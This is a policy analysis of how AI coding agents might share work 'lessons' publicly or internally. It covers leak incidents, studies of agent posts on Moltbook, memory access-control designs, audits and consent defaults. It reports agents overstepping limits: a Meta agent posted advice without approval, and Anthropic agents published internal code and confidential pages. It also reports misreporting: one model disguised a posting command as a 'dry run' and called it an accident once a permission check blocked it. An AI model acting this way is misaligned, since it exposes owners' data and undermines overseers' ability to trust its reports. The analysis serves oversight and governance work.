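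| Samsung, spring 2023 | Source code and meeting notes, to OpenAI | Employees entered them into ChatGPT. | Samsung banned such tools on its devices and networks. |
| Anthropic, March 2026 | Unpublished drafts, to anyone | The company left them in an unsecured data store. | Anthropic confirmed that it was testing a new model. |
| Anthropic, March 2026 | More than 500,000 lines of Claude Code's source, to anyone | The company made a mistake in a software release. | Copies spread online. |
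| Meta, March 2026 | An agent's reply, to staff on an internal forum | The agent posted it without approval. | An employee followed its bad advice and exposed other data. |
| Anthropic, reported April 2026 | Internal code, to anyone | An agent posted it on a public page. | Anthropic adjusted the model's training. |
| Anthropic, reported April 2026 | Confidential information, on pages that outsiders could open | Agents made the pages to show it to employees. | Anthropic added automatic filters. |

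The Samsung case is the best known but the least relevant here, because ChatGPT had no access to the code until employees pasted it in. A coding agent has already read the code, so a ban on pasting does little to limit what it can share.

No agent is known to have chosen to publish anything in the two Anthropic leaks of March 2026. Fortune (2026) found the drafts in a store that anyone could search, along with details of a private event for chief executives. The source code went out with a product release. Forbidding agents to share lessons would not prevent either kind of mistake. Such leaks may become harder to separate from agents' actions, though, because agents increasingly write the configuration files and release scripts in which these mistakes occur.

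### Agents that posted without approval

An employee at Meta asked a technical question on an internal forum, and an engineer used an in-house agent to analyze it. The agent then posted an answer without the engineer's approval, according to The Information's *Inside Meta, a Rogue AI Agent Triggers Security Alert* (2026). The Verge's *A rogue AI led to a serious security incident at Meta* (2026) adds that only the engineer was supposed to see the answer.

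The Decoder's *A rogue AI agent caused a serious security incident at Meta* reports that a second employee followed the agent's advice, which opened systems with company and user data to unauthorized staff for nearly two hours. The post itself did not expose the sensitive data. Meta rated the incident at its second-highest severity level. A spokesperson said nobody had mishandled user data.

A shared lesson could go wrong in a similar way. The agent gave a colleague wrong technical advice in a place where people expect usable answers. Confidentiality had little to do with it, so a filter for names and account numbers would not have stopped the reply. The engineer might have caught the error if the agent had shown them the draft first.

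Anthropic's cases come from its own staff's use of Claude Mythos Preview, a model it described in April 2026. An earlier version of the model was preparing code for an employee and posted it as a public gist, a GitHub page for sharing snippets. The *Claude Mythos Preview System Card* lists this as a reckless leak of internal technical material, against the user's intent.

In other sessions, agents used services to show confidential information to employees, but outsiders could also open the pages. Anthropic found no malicious intent in the transcripts. The agents seem to have picked a convenient way to display something without considering who else could see it. A coding agent could make the same mistake by saving a lesson meant for the team in a store that is open to everyone.

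In another case, an employee had told an earlier version of the model to take only read-only actions, but it needed information that it could get only by posting a comment on GitHub. It wrote a command that would have posted the comment while printing that this was a dry run and nothing was being posted. The permission check blocked the command, and the model then claimed it had been an accident. A person who relied on the printed message rather than the check would have been misled. Anthropic says it saw clearly dishonest behavior of this kind in fewer than 0.0002% of completions (single model outputs) and never clearly in the final version.

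### What agents post on Moltbook

Agents have written much more in public on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in late January 2026. The agents that post there also work as personal assistants and coding agents. *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026) compares their posting to how developers use Stack Overflow alongside their jobs.

An owner connects an agent to Moltbook by installing a skill file. Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues explain in *Form Without Function* (2026) that the file tells the agent to fetch a checklist from the site's server every 30 minutes and follow it. The owner consents in advance, as when installing a plugin that shares lessons, and the site can change the checklist afterward.

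In *Behavioral Transfer in AI Agents*, Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) matched 10,659 of these agents with their owners' Twitter accounts. They had a model check 44,588 posts from the site's first week for personal information about the owners, excluding the kinds already given in an agent's public profile. The model found such information in 14.0% of the posts, and 34.6% of the agents had disclosed some at least once.

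About three-quarters of the disclosing posts revealed something about the owner's work. One agent said it helped its owner with Android development and had recently built an app package from scratch. That is harmless by itself, and the category also includes details like job titles, so 34.6% is not the share of agents that leaked a secret. Among the more serious posts, one described an owner's illness and medication, and another said that courts had seized its owner's bank accounts.

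The researchers checked a sample of the model's confident findings by hand and found that 12% were wrong. They also left out 3,381 less certain findings, although about 59% of a sample of those were right. If the error rates in the samples held for both groups, the share of disclosing posts would be about 17%.

Some posts also seemed to contain credentials:

- In the first 12 days of posts and comments, Brach, Beltoft and colleagues (2026), in *The Moltbook Files*, found 48 strings that looked like access keys, 140 that looked like passwords and 7 that looked like recovery phrases for cryptocurrency wallets.
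- In 40 days of data, Zerhoudi and colleagues found four strings each that looked like keys for GitHub and the payment company Stripe, among others. None of the keys they could test worked.

Both groups searched for patterns, so a made-up password in a tutorial could count as a match. Real keys may also have expired or been revoked, since some were several days old when the researchers tried them. Neither study confirmed that an agent had published a working credential.

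It is also unclear how much the agents themselves decided what to post. *When Agents Talk* (2026) points out that owners write the files that set an agent's personality and posting rules, and these files may be strict or leave the agent a lot of freedom. According to *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* (2026), the site doesn't keep people from taking part, so a person may have written some of the posts.

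Luo and colleagues think the disclosures were mostly unintended, partly because owners who wanted to share such facts would probably have had the agent present them neutrally or positively. This argument is weak for some of the posts, because an owner hoping for donations might well ask for a sad story about money. Their other results are more persuasive. Agents resembled their owners in topics, tone and style, even when the owner had written no public profile for the agent, and agents that resembled their owners more closely were more likely to disclose something. This would make sense if agents pick up details during everyday work and later repeat them, though the effect on disclosure was small.

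The checklist had a clearer effect. Around March 1, a new version included an instruction not to post merely because time had passed. Average posts per day fell from 33,868 to 17,616, although Zerhoudi and colleagues had only a few days of data after the change. Advice that appeared only in a reference document, such as to upvote helpful posts, had little effect until it became a step in the checklist. If coding agents behave similarly, a warning about confidentiality will work better as a step just before posting than in a separate code of conduct like the one on Stack Overflow for Agents.

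### How many cases are confirmed

The reply at Meta and the public gist at Anthropic are the only two individual incidents from ordinary work that clearly belong under the third cause, an agent that posted without being asked. The companies involved confirmed both. Only the gist went outside the company, and neither agent was contributing to a collection of lessons. Anthropic's web pages are further cases, but the company gave only a rate, not a count. The notes that OpenAI's agents left in an outside memory service in July 2026 came from a security test rather than ordinary work. Moltbook doesn't add a confirmed case, because the agents' owners had connected them to a site for posting and may have asked for particular posts.

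There are too few known cases to estimate how often coding agents publish things without being asked. The small number is only weak evidence that they rarely do, because most companies would not notice. Anthropic found its cases by running automatic checks on its staff's sessions, and the Meta incident became public because journalists saw an internal report. A post that caused no visible trouble would probably stay unknown.

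Anthropic's rate gives a rough idea of the scale. The pages that outsiders could open appeared in fewer than 0.0002% of completions, or 2 in a million. Suppose a company's agents handle 4,000 tasks a month and each task takes 250 completions:

4,000 × 250 × 0.000002 = 2.

The company would have fewer than two such cases a month. The task figures are invented, and Anthropic's rate includes only the cases its monitoring caught before it added the filters. Still, a rate that looks negligible for one output could mean several exposures a year at a company of ordinary size.

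The past is also a poor guide because agents had few places to publish lessons before Stack Overflow opened its collection in June. On Moltbook, where agents could post and had a standing instruction to visit, about a third of those studied revealed something about their owners within a week. As more coding agents get access to public collections, the number of disclosures could rise quickly even if the models become more careful.

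Incident reports would be more useful if they included the instructions the agent had been given. The published accounts of the gist and the Meta reply show that the user didn't want the post, but not whether it resulted from a general instruction to be helpful, a tool's default setting or the model's own judgment. A company could fix a bad default quickly, but a fault in the model's judgment might reappear in every product that uses the model.

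## How principals can authorize and audit sharing

Companies already have rules for who may read, change and publish their documents, and most of these rules can cover the lessons that coding agents write. Someone decides which lessons may go to which audience, software outside the agent enforces the decision, and someone else checks the results. This software can prevent leaks that instructions to the agent don't, but only if each lesson is labeled correctly and every route to the store where lessons are kept goes through the same check.

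### What ordinary data governance asks for

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, a catalog that federal agencies and many companies use. The table applies seven of its practices to lessons.

| Practice | What the catalog asks for | What it means for a lesson |
|---|---|---|
| Classification labels | Only authorized people can change the labels that control access. | An agent may suggest a label but can't change "team" to "public". |
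| Need to know | People, and programs acting for them, get only the access their work requires. | The 15-second timeout goes only to agents whose work calls the risk-scoring service. |
| Retention limits | The organization manages how long it keeps information and how it disposes of it. | Every lesson has an expiry date. |
| Data-loss prevention | Content moves on only after it has passed its filters. | A scanner reads each outgoing lesson and blocks it if the scan fails or doesn't finish. |
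| Separation of duties | The people who run access control don't also run the audit. | The agent drafts, a person approves, and someone else keeps the log. |
| Public release | Named, trained people review content before posting it and again at intervals. | A developer needs authority and training to approve a public lesson. |
| External systems | The organization agrees on terms with the operator or bans the system. | Developers can't connect the company's agents to a personal cq account. |

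The rule on public release covers an organization's own public systems and leaves posts on outside forums to company policy. A company that copied the rule unchanged might have nothing that covers posts to a public commons.

NIST requires organizations to tell account managers, within a set time, when a person's need to know changes. A developer who moves to another team should therefore stop receiving the old team's lessons. The catalog also lists a "motivated intruder" test, in which someone tries to identify people in data that no longer names them. The payments company could adapt this by asking an engineer who doesn't know its plans to guess them from all its public lessons.

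*Governed Collaborative Memory as Artificial Selection in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) argues that, besides setting access rules, someone must select which candidate memories become shared, because shared memories influence how later agents behave. The approver should therefore judge whether a lesson is sound and decide who may read it.

### Enforcement outside the model

NIST describes an ideal enforcement mechanism, called a reference monitor, which is tamper-proof, checks every access and is small enough to test completely. An instruction to a model has none of these properties. Misleading text in a file can override it, the model may ignore it at any step, and nobody can test every situation. In the workplace chats that Ruzzetti and colleagues studied, GPT-5.5 still leaked some information under the strictest prompt.

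Liu (2026), in *Authorization Before Context*, applies a fixed rule before the model receives its prompt. Each stored item *F* keeps the audience that was present when the agent recorded it, Aud(*F*). The software may add the item to the prompt for a conversation *C* only if

V(*C*) ⊆ Aud(*F*),

where V(*C*) is the set of people and agents who can see the conversation. An item from a team chat can come up again in a private conversation with one member, but an item from that private conversation can't come up in the team chat. If the software can't tell who is present, it assumes that everyone is and supplies only public items.

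An agent that writes for a public commons has everyone as its audience. Under Liu's rule, the store would therefore never give it the failed redesign, so it couldn't leak the design from memory. A filter on the agent's output acts after the model has read the design, and the model may describe it in words the filter doesn't recognize.

Liu tested the rule on 79 synthetic scenarios. No forbidden fact entered the prompt, and every permitted one did. Liu acknowledges that the first result follows from the rule itself. Checking every route by which stored text could reach a prompt was more informative. One route supplied summaries that combined facts from several audiences. The software withheld these summaries from everyone but the owner because it couldn't check each fact separately. A company that merges lessons from several teams would have the same problem.

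The rule covers stored memory, not files that the agent has opened for its current task. The agent that repaired the batch job still has the redesign in its trajectory, so it shouldn't hold the credentials to post to a public commons. A separate publishing program could hold them and accept only drafts that an authorized person has approved. The rule also can't widen an audience, because Liu didn't want software to infer who else might be allowed to know something. A person would have to decide on every promotion.

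### What a wrong label lets through

*AIM* (Johnson, Kumankumah and colleagues, 2026) describes a Microsoft system in which a language model labels each memory private or public, and the search index returns private memories only to their owner. The index applies the labels reliably, but the model can mislabel a private memory as public, which would let other users retrieve it.

With GPT-5.4, the labels were right 96.0% of the time across four subject areas and 93.7% of the time on coding. At the coding error rate, 63 of every 1,000 lessons written by a company's agents would have the wrong label. Some of these errors would only hide a harmless lesson from colleagues, but others would expose a private one, since the index would enforce the wrong labels too. The coding result is also less impressive than it sounds, because 32 of the 40 coding memories were private and labeling everything private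 would have scored about 80%.

The model's instructions concern personal privacy. They list announcements, team events and shared resources as signs of public information, and preferences, schedules, health and finances as signs of private information. The failed redesign resembles a shared resource more than a health record, so the model might well label it public. Public memories in this system are available to every user, so on a shared platform the design could reach competitors, as it could with MIXUA. Johnson and colleagues suggest limiting public memories to particular groups in future versions.

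A company can still use a model's guesses about how sensitive a lesson is, as long as those guesses can only narrow the lesson's audience. The agent could mark a lesson as more sensitive than the policy requires, but only a person could mark it as less sensitive. A wrong label would then usually keep a useful lesson from some people rather than expose a secret.

### Permissions that change

Rezazadeh, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Collaborative Memory*, derive access from how the agent learned something, so nobody has to guess a label. Each memory *m* keeps a fixed record of the agents that contributed to it, *A*(*m*), and the resources they used, *R*(*m*). When user *u* works with agent *a* at time *t*, the store supplies the memory only if

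*A*(*m*) ⊆ *A*(*u*, *t*) and *R*(*m*) ⊆ *R*(*a*, *t*).

The user must currently have access to every agent that contributed to a memory, and the user's agent must have access to every resource behind it. Suppose lesson 2 came from the batch job's repository and the risk-scoring service's logs. A contractor whose agent can open only the repository wouldn't receive the lesson. If the company later gave that agent access to the logs, the lesson would appear at the next search and disappear when the access ended.

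Rezazadeh and colleagues gradually gave five simulated users access to five collections of scientific texts, then withdrew it. Accuracy rose and fell with access, and agents used only the collections their users were allowed to use at the time. In a separate test on news articles, where half of the users' questions overlapped, sharing reduced calls to outside resources by up to 61%. A language model rewrote memories before the system stored them, and the researchers acknowledge that the model could still break the policy.

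This method can be too strict. The agent found the fault in the public library while working in a private repository, so only people with access to that repository could read the lesson. If the agent reproduces the fault in a new project, the record of the new lesson lists only the public library, which is a reason to share that lesson more widely.

### Gaps that live tests found

Even a sound rule fails if one route to the memory store doesn't apply it. In *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Margalit, Cohen-Inger and colleagues (2026) tested MemClaw, a commercial memory service their own team built. They looked at who can read a memory, which version is current, where it came from and how it spreads.

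In the access test, four groups of six agents shared one customer account. One agent in each group stored one secret for itself and one for its group, and all 24 agents then tried to find all eight secrets. Agents weren't entitled to the secret in 164 of the 192 attempts, but they found it in 72 of those (44%), even though they asked for results from their own group. Their searches used a key for the whole account. In another test, 80 searches by agents from outside the group found nothing, so a company that ran only that test would have missed the problem.

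The fault was clearer when an agent fetched a memory directly by its identifier. The service identified the agent but checked only whether it belonged to the same customer as the memory, so an agent without permission to read across groups could open another group's memory. The developers fixed this the next day. A new test covered direct fetches but didn't repeat the searches. The service refused all 36 forbidden fetches and replied as if the memory didn't exist.

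In the test of versions, the newer of two conflicting facts replaced the older in all 90 cases where the service accepted both. But a filter for near-duplicates had rejected 206 of the 400 writes, partly because a correction looks much like the text it corrects. If the risk-scoring service later needed 20 seconds, the store might reject the new lesson as a copy of the old one.

Other products have similar limits. The database company Neo4j's *Cross-agent memory sharing* warns that storing a user's identifier with a memory doesn't ensure that every search filters by it. Before relying on a memory store, a company should create two test accounts with different access rights and check what each can retrieve through every route, including search, direct fetch and export.

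### A sample authorization

The payments company could adopt the authorization below. Its release reviewer is someone outside the developer's team who knows the company's unannounced plans.

| Kind of lesson | Audience | Approver | Expiry | Contributor's name | Who can revoke it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fault in public software that the agent has reproduced in fresh code | Everyone | A trained developer, and the release reviewer for listed software | Recheck at each new release | Shown if the developer agrees | Developer or release reviewer, by request to the host |
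| Behavior of an internal service | Staff whose agents may use the service | The developer | Six months, or when the service changes | Shown to those staff | The service's team |
| Internal design, including failures | Staff with access to that system's code | The developer | One year | Hidden | The system's team lead |
| General version of an internal lesson | Everyone | The system's team lead and the release reviewer | Approval lapses after 30 days if unused; yearly review once published | A new pseudonym for each entry | Release reviewer, by request to the host |
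| Working preference | The developer's own agents | The developer | Until the developer changes it | Not needed | The developer |
| Personal data, passwords and keys | Nobody | Nobody | Delete when found | None | Not applicable |

Four terms apply to every row:

- Material from a client's systems needs the client's written consent before it leaves the project.
- Security weaknesses go privately to the software's maintainers through the company's security team.
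- A lesson that fits no row stays with the developer who ran the task.
- The authorization ends after a year unless the company renews it, and the security team can stop all public sharing at once by canceling the publishing program's credentials.

Lesson 1 can be published the same day. The agent reproduces the library fault in a new project, the developer reads the entry, and the publishing program posts it. When the maintainers release a fix, the developer updates the entry to list the releases that have the fault.

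For lesson 2, the exact timeout goes to colleagues whose agents use the risk-scoring service. If someone proposes the general version, the release reviewer reads it alongside the company's other public entries and would probably ask the agent to remove the ratio of 15 to 5. Lesson 3 is never recorded as a lesson. The scanner removes the customer's name and account number from any draft and alerts the developer, who can continue with the rest of the draft.

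Colleagues who can read the batch job's code may read an account of the failed redesign in lesson 4 that omits the developer's name. The team lead would probably refuse to approve the general version if other companies could recognize the system from it. The agent shares lesson 5 only with the developer.

An approver who didn't know about the launch would also mistake the fault in the library for Brazilian instant payments for an ordinary fault in public software. The release reviewer therefore keeps a private list of software that needs extra review. A delay could reveal the plan, so the publishing program should also send the reviewer some ordinary faults at random and give the same message each time.

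### Logs and source passages

An audit checks whether agents and approvers followed the authorization. The company logs every write, records the source of each lesson, reads a sample of them, plants marker facts, and practices withdrawing a lesson.

The log should record every write, promotion, retrieval and deletion, including refused writes. Each entry should include the time, the agent, the developer, the audience, the approver, the rule that allowed or blocked the action and a link to any earlier lesson. Refused writes should be logged because fewer leaks can simply mean less sharing, as Jiang and colleagues found. Under NIST's separation of duties, a team lead who approves lessons shouldn't be able to edit the log.

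The company also keeps the source passage, the few lines of the trajectory that support the lesson, under the same access rules as the original project. An auditor can then check whether the lesson is true and see what the agent removed. Claude Code deletes its session records after 30 days by default, so the software has to copy the passage when the agent writes the lesson.

Links between versions let an auditor trace a public entry back through the company's version to the original note. In MemClaw, all 50 test chains of four linked records led back to the right writers. Earlier runs lost some chains because the service rejects writes beyond ten per second. The company's software should therefore retry rejected writes and report any lesson without a source.

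### Reading a sample

Next, an auditor compares a random sample of published lessons with their sources and counts the lessons that reveal something confidential. Suppose the company publishes 12,000 lessons a year. The table gives 95% ranges calculated with the Wilson method, which Margalit and colleagues also used.

| Lessons read | Leaks found | Plausible leak rate | Leaks among 12,000 lessons |
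|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 0 | 0% to 4.6% | Up to about 550 |
| 300 | 0 | 0% to 1.3% | Up to about 150 |
| 300 | 6 | 0.9% to 4.3% | About 110 to 515 |

If the auditor finds no leaks in *n* lessons, the upper limit is

1.96² / (*n* + 1.96²).

To support a claim of no more than one leak a year, the company would need to check about 46,000 lessons and find no leaks, but that is nearly four times as many lessons as it publishes. Sampling can reveal a bad process, but it can't confirm that leaks are that rare.

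The auditor should sample each kind of lesson separately, because a combined average could hide a serious problem in the general versions of internal lessons, which are fewer and riskier than the library faults. The auditor should also read a larger share of these general versions than of the library faults.

### Planted markers

Marker facts are invented details that should never leave a certain place. NIST's catalog calls planting them "tainting". The payments company could set up a test service with a made-up name, a documented timeout of 5 seconds and a real one of 47. It would ask an agent to repair a job that calls the service, then search the shared stores and public collections itself for the name and the 47-second timeout. Finding the name would show that an agent had copied text, and finding the unusual number could reveal a paraphrase.

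This test is harder than the one for MIXUA because the agent needs the marker to do its work and has a reason to put it in a lesson. The test service must be separate from real systems so that nobody relies on the false timeout.

The company can also use markers to test the auditors. If it adds 20 marked lessons to an auditor's copy of the sample and the auditor catches 16, the auditor probably misses about a fifth of the real leaks too. If the auditor reports six leaks, the sample probably contains seven or eight. With only 20 markers, the auditor's true catch rate could be anywhere from 58% to 92%.

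### Recalling a lesson

Suppose a colleague's agent has already copied the failed redesign into another team's store. To recall it, the company would:

1. Block the lesson in the store so that no more agents can retrieve it.
2. Follow the links to every merged or rewritten version and block those too.
3. Use the retrieval log to find the agents that received it.
4. Search those agents' notes, the developers' machines and the repositories they worked in, and delete any copies.
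5. Ask the agents questions that the lesson would answer.

The last step is necessary because some assistants in *GATEMEM* still revealed information that a user had told them to delete. Changing permissions isn't enough either, because it stops later reads from the original store but doesn't affect copies elsewhere. The company can practice the procedure with a marker lesson and record how many copies it fails to find.

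A company usually can't recall a lesson once it is public. The host may agree to hide it, but the company can't reach copies in other companies' stores or in trained models. Expiry dates don't remove those copies either. Markers work only in collections that the company can search. The company can still use the log and source passage to show what it revealed and who approved it, which could help it argue that it took reasonable measures to protect its secrets.

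An auditor who samples lessons only after they are public also finds leaks too late. The publishing program could hold approved entries for a day so the auditor can sample them before release, with an exception for urgent warnings about widely used libraries.

### The log as a new store of secrets

These records could make the problem worse. A log of refused lessons would put the company's most sensitive drafts in one place, including the failed redesign and perhaps the customer's account number. Anyone who got into the log would find them already sorted and summarized by agents.

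The log can avoid most of this by leaving out the text. An entry could point to the source passage in the original project and include a fingerprint, a short code computed from the text that lets an auditor recognize an identical copy. The software should compute the fingerprint with a secret key, because otherwise someone could compute the codes for every possible account number and find the one that matches. If the scanner blocks a draft because of a password or personal data, the log needs to record only the rule that blocked it.

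*Shared Selective Persistent Memory for Agentic LLM Systems* (2026) takes a similar approach to shared workspaces. Each workspace stores settings, code and version history, but no conversations, reasoning or tool logs. Owners can share it with stewards, who can edit it, and viewers, who can't change the original. Leaving out the conversations, reasoning and logs limits what a viewer can learn, but it also means an auditor couldn't check where a lesson came from. The payments company would still need to keep source passages elsewhere and give an auditor access to them for one review at a time.

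If the company deletes the passages behind refused drafts after 90 days, nobody can later check whether the refusals were right. It seems reasonable to accept this for refused drafts, which never reached a reader, but to keep the passage behind a stored lesson for as long as the lesson is in use.

Even without any text, the log shows which developers' agents tried to share things they shouldn't have. If managers used it to judge performance, developers might turn off the agent's memory or work through personal accounts that the company can't audit. The authorization should forbid managers from using the log this way and let developers see the entries about their own work. Wang and colleagues similarly say that users of a shared memory need to be able to inspect and delete what it learned from them.

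## Which default the arguments support

A default is what the agent does about sharing when no principal has given it an instruction. Many developers will never give one, so the default will decide what happens to most lessons. Products and projects already use five, or something close to them:

1. **Keep lessons in the user's own memory.** Claude Code's automatic notes stay on one machine.
2. **Ask about each lesson.** cq and Stack Overflow for Agents both tell agents to show the developer a draft.
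3. **Share within the organization but not outside.** In 2025, Devin gave its stored knowledge to all of an organization's sessions.
4. **Share publicly after filtering unless told not to.** The nearest example is Context Hub, a tool that gives coding agents current documentation and is starting to collect their feedback on it. In Ng (2026), *Let’s Help Agents Share Their Work*, the AI researcher Andrew Ng, who works on the tool, explains that users who object can add a line to a configuration file.
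5. **Let the setting decide.** Agents publish lessons from public repositories and keep lessons from private ones inside. The Cloud Native Computing Foundation's contributor website, which requires a lesson from every session, is the public half of this rule.

### The case for sharing widely

Wilson argues that millions of agent sessions repeat the same failures every day, wasting electricity and water each time. That figure is an assertion, but the faulty library is a clear example of the waste. If 20 outside developers run into the fault and each loses half an hour worth $30, one published lesson saves them $600 in total. Publishing it might cost the payments company $5 of a developer's time.

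The company still has little reason to spend the $5. It already has the fix, and it can read other companies' lessons whether or not it contributes any. Economists call such a resource a public good. Everyone can use it without using it up, so too few people supply it. A default of sharing would solve this problem because nobody would have to volunteer.

Ng's argument starts from the problem that models learned from old code and often call outdated interfaces. When an agent tries what the current documentation says and finds an error, Ng wants that feedback to reach the people who maintain the documentation, and through them every other agent. This is a strong argument for publishing lesson 1. It gives much less support to publishing the failed redesign, because it concerns feedback on documentation that outsiders can already read.

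People are also writing less of this knowledge down themselves. Han, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied Stack Overflow questions from 2020 to 2025 in *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production*. Basic questions fell from about a third of the total before ChatGPT's release to about 7% three years later, while advanced questions rose from 15% to 54%. Easy questions declined mainly on subjects that already had plenty of material.

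New software still needs public answers, even if nobody needs the ones that every model knows. A library released last week has no old answers, and a developer whose agent solves the problem privately leaves nothing for the next person. The decline in public help-seeking isn't universal, though. *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (2026) rules out a fall of more than 3.4% in informational help-seeking posts on Reddit, and cites earlier research that found a 25% fall on Stack Overflow.

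If companies did contribute, a public collection might last. The political economist Elinor Ostrom studied fisheries, forests and irrigation systems that their users had managed well, some for centuries. In the Nobel lecture *Beyond Markets and States*, Ostrom (2009) reported that simply letting people talk to each other reduced overuse in experiments, contrary to what game theory predicted. Copying a lesson doesn't use it up, but people have limited time to check and correct lessons. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence*, therefore applies Ostrom's eight conditions to shared AI resources. The right-hand column below applies them to lessons.

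| Ostrom's condition | In a public collection of lessons |
|---|---|
| Clear boundaries | The host defines what counts as a lesson and who may contribute. |
| Contributions that match benefits and local conditions | Companies whose agents search often also supply or review lessons. |
| Users can change the rules | Contributors have a vote on the filter and the default. |
| Monitoring that answers to users | Contributors can check what the filter let through. |
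| Graduated sanctions | A careless contributor first loses publishing rights for a week. |
| Quick, cheap ways to settle disputes | A company can get a confidential entry hidden the same day. |
| Freedom to organize | The law lets contributors run the collection through a body of their own. |
| Nested layers | Teams and companies keep their own stores beneath the public one. |

cq's design has the nested layers, but it lacks a quick way to remove an accurate entry that is confidential. The conditions also give less support to automatic publication than to a commons as such. The people in Ostrom's cases knew they were members and could help change the rules. A developer whose agent publishes because of a vendor's setting may know nothing about it. *Governed Collaborative Memory as Artificial Selection in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* similarly treats entry into a shared memory as a collective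 decision, with a person or an agreed process settling disputes.

### The case for restraint

A company can publish a lesson later if it holds it back now, but it can't reliably take the lesson back after publishing it. *How To Think About End-To-End Encryption and AI* (2024) makes this point about messaging services that train AI on users' data, since opting out later doesn't remove the data's influence from models already trained on it. It recommends that services get opt-in consent and ask for it again periodically.

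Some lessons lose more value than others when sharing is delayed. A warning about a faulty release loses much of its value within days, while general advice about timeouts is as useful next month as it is now. The fact that sharing can't be undone is therefore a better reason to hold back the general versions of lessons 2 and 4 than to hold back lesson 1.

Developers are free to risk their own secrets to help strangers, but a public default would also risk the secrets of people who didn't choose to share them. The customer in the log has no access to the agent's settings, and a client may not know that the consultancy's agents share anything.

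Trust can suffer even when a company has an innocent explanation. In September 2026, a blogger called ferstar noticed that ZCode, a coding agent from the Chinese company Zhipu, was using an unusual amount of disk space. *智谱ZCode偷传代码风波追踪*, a report by 林 and 郑 on a Chinese news site, describes the blogger's findings. Whenever a user was logged in, ZCode packed up the whole project with its history and uploaded it. One package listed about 42,000 files, more than 80% of them from the project's history, where deleted passwords can survive. Two settings appeared to prevent the uploads, but one controlled only training and the other only indexing on the server.

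ZCode uploaded raw code to its vendor, Zhipu. Zhipu apologized, blamed a feature that had been on by default at launch, and said it destroyed the data after use. It also withdrew features, according to Smith's *Your AI Coding Assistant Has the Keys to the Repo* (2026). Uploading raw code is worse than publishing a filtered lesson, but developers who discover any unexpected sharing may turn off the agent's memory altogether, and then their colleagues lose the harmless lessons too.

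### What happens when people have to opt out

*Who sets the consent signal?* (Lawenda, 2026) measured how defaults affect a related choice, whether a website refuses to let AI companies train on its content. The study covered 3.4 million sites in five European countries. The refusal was present on 60% to 95% of sites where the platform added it by default, but on at most 2.1% where owners had to switch it on. Different platforms attract different owners, so the default may not explain the whole gap.

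If developers behaved like these site owners, a public collection would get at most 21 contributors per 1,000 developers under an opt-in rule and at least 600 under an opt-out rule. This gap is the best practical argument for opt-out sharing, but it is also a reason to doubt that the extra contributors would have agreed. Lawenda calls the result "delegated consent" because the platform sends the signal on the owner's behalf.

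In 2023, GitHub let individual Copilot users opt in to having their code used as training data. Since April 24, 2026, it may use their data unless they opt out. In explaining the change, GitHub said that training on Microsoft employees' sessions had already led users to accept more of Copilot's suggestions. GitHub doesn't train on private repositories "at rest", but it may use prompts, snippets and file names from sessions in those repositories.

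HotHardware's *GitHub Reverses Course And Will Train AI On Your Copilot Data* reported 172 downvotes and 66 mostly negative comments on the announcement's discussion page. TechSpot reported that people were particularly angry about having to opt out. A few hundred reactions can't represent all of Copilot's users, but institutions responded too. Washington State University's *GitHub Copilot Interaction Data Usage Policy* bars the use of personal Copilot plans on the university's code unless training is off and the user has written approval.

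In 2025, Anthropic changed its terms to allow training on consumers' chats and coding sessions. Existing users who wanted to keep using Claude had until October 8 to choose whether to agree (Anthropic, *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy*). The original deadline was September 28 (Anthropic, *Updates to our Privacy Policy*). If users agree, Anthropic keeps their data for five years instead of 30 days.

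Anthropic presents training on users' data as a choice, while heise online's *Opt-out required* calls it an opt-out and notes that Anthropic had previously stood out by not training on such data. *Privacy Is Not Just Memorization!* (2025) also objects that rating an answer can override a user's privacy settings. According to Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* (2026), when a user gives a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, the company stores the whole related conversation for up to five years. If a host treated a thumbs-up on a lesson as permission to publish, a developer could likewise agree to much more than they realized.

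Requiring an answer before the agent starts is fairer than a setting that nobody mentions, because the developer sees the question. But as with installing a plugin, the developer would be deciding about lessons that don't exist yet. GitHub and Anthropic both exempted business customers, which suggests that neither considered an opt-out acceptable for work that belongs to an organization, where many of the riskiest lessons come from.

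### Whether "ask each time" survives approval fatigue

Asking users about every lesson seems to avoid these problems only if they read what they approve. Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of the requested commands are probably safe, so the figure alone doesn't show that people are careless.

Anthropic ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers in which it replaced the text of one prompt partway through each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users, and Anthropic was making the case for the automated check. Even so, few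 companies would want to rely on a reviewer who misses about 95% of dangerous commands late in a session.

People describe themselves as more careful than that. In a survey of 107 software practitioners, *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), 47.7% said they read permission requests carefully. A third admitted they had become less careful over time, and a fifth approved requests by default. In a smaller study, *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), only 3 of 16 participants said they read prompts carefully, and 13 used "Always Allow" just to make them go away.

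Bad prompts make this worse. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that user review contributed to 105. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the prompt didn't make clear what the command would do.

Setting rules in advance doesn't necessarily help people stop an agent from overreaching. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), people without software backgrounds supervised an agent through a simulated day. One group first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules and later approved most of the actions that went beyond the task. This group blocked 20 percentage points less of the agent's overreach than people who reviewed every action individually. A company's sharing policy should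 therefore allow or forbid sharing outright wherever it can.

People may review lessons better than commands. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it shows them, compared with 3% of permission prompts, and a lesson is more like a plan because it is a short text about work the developer knows. Lessons can also be reviewed later. If an agent drafts four a day, the developer could read all 20 together on Friday instead of being interrupted for each one.

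Narrow standing permissions would reduce the number further. Participants in *Options, Not Clicks* granted limited permissions 3.5 times as often with a system that offered them. A developer who wouldn't agree to "always publish" might agree to "always publish faults you reproduced using only public code".

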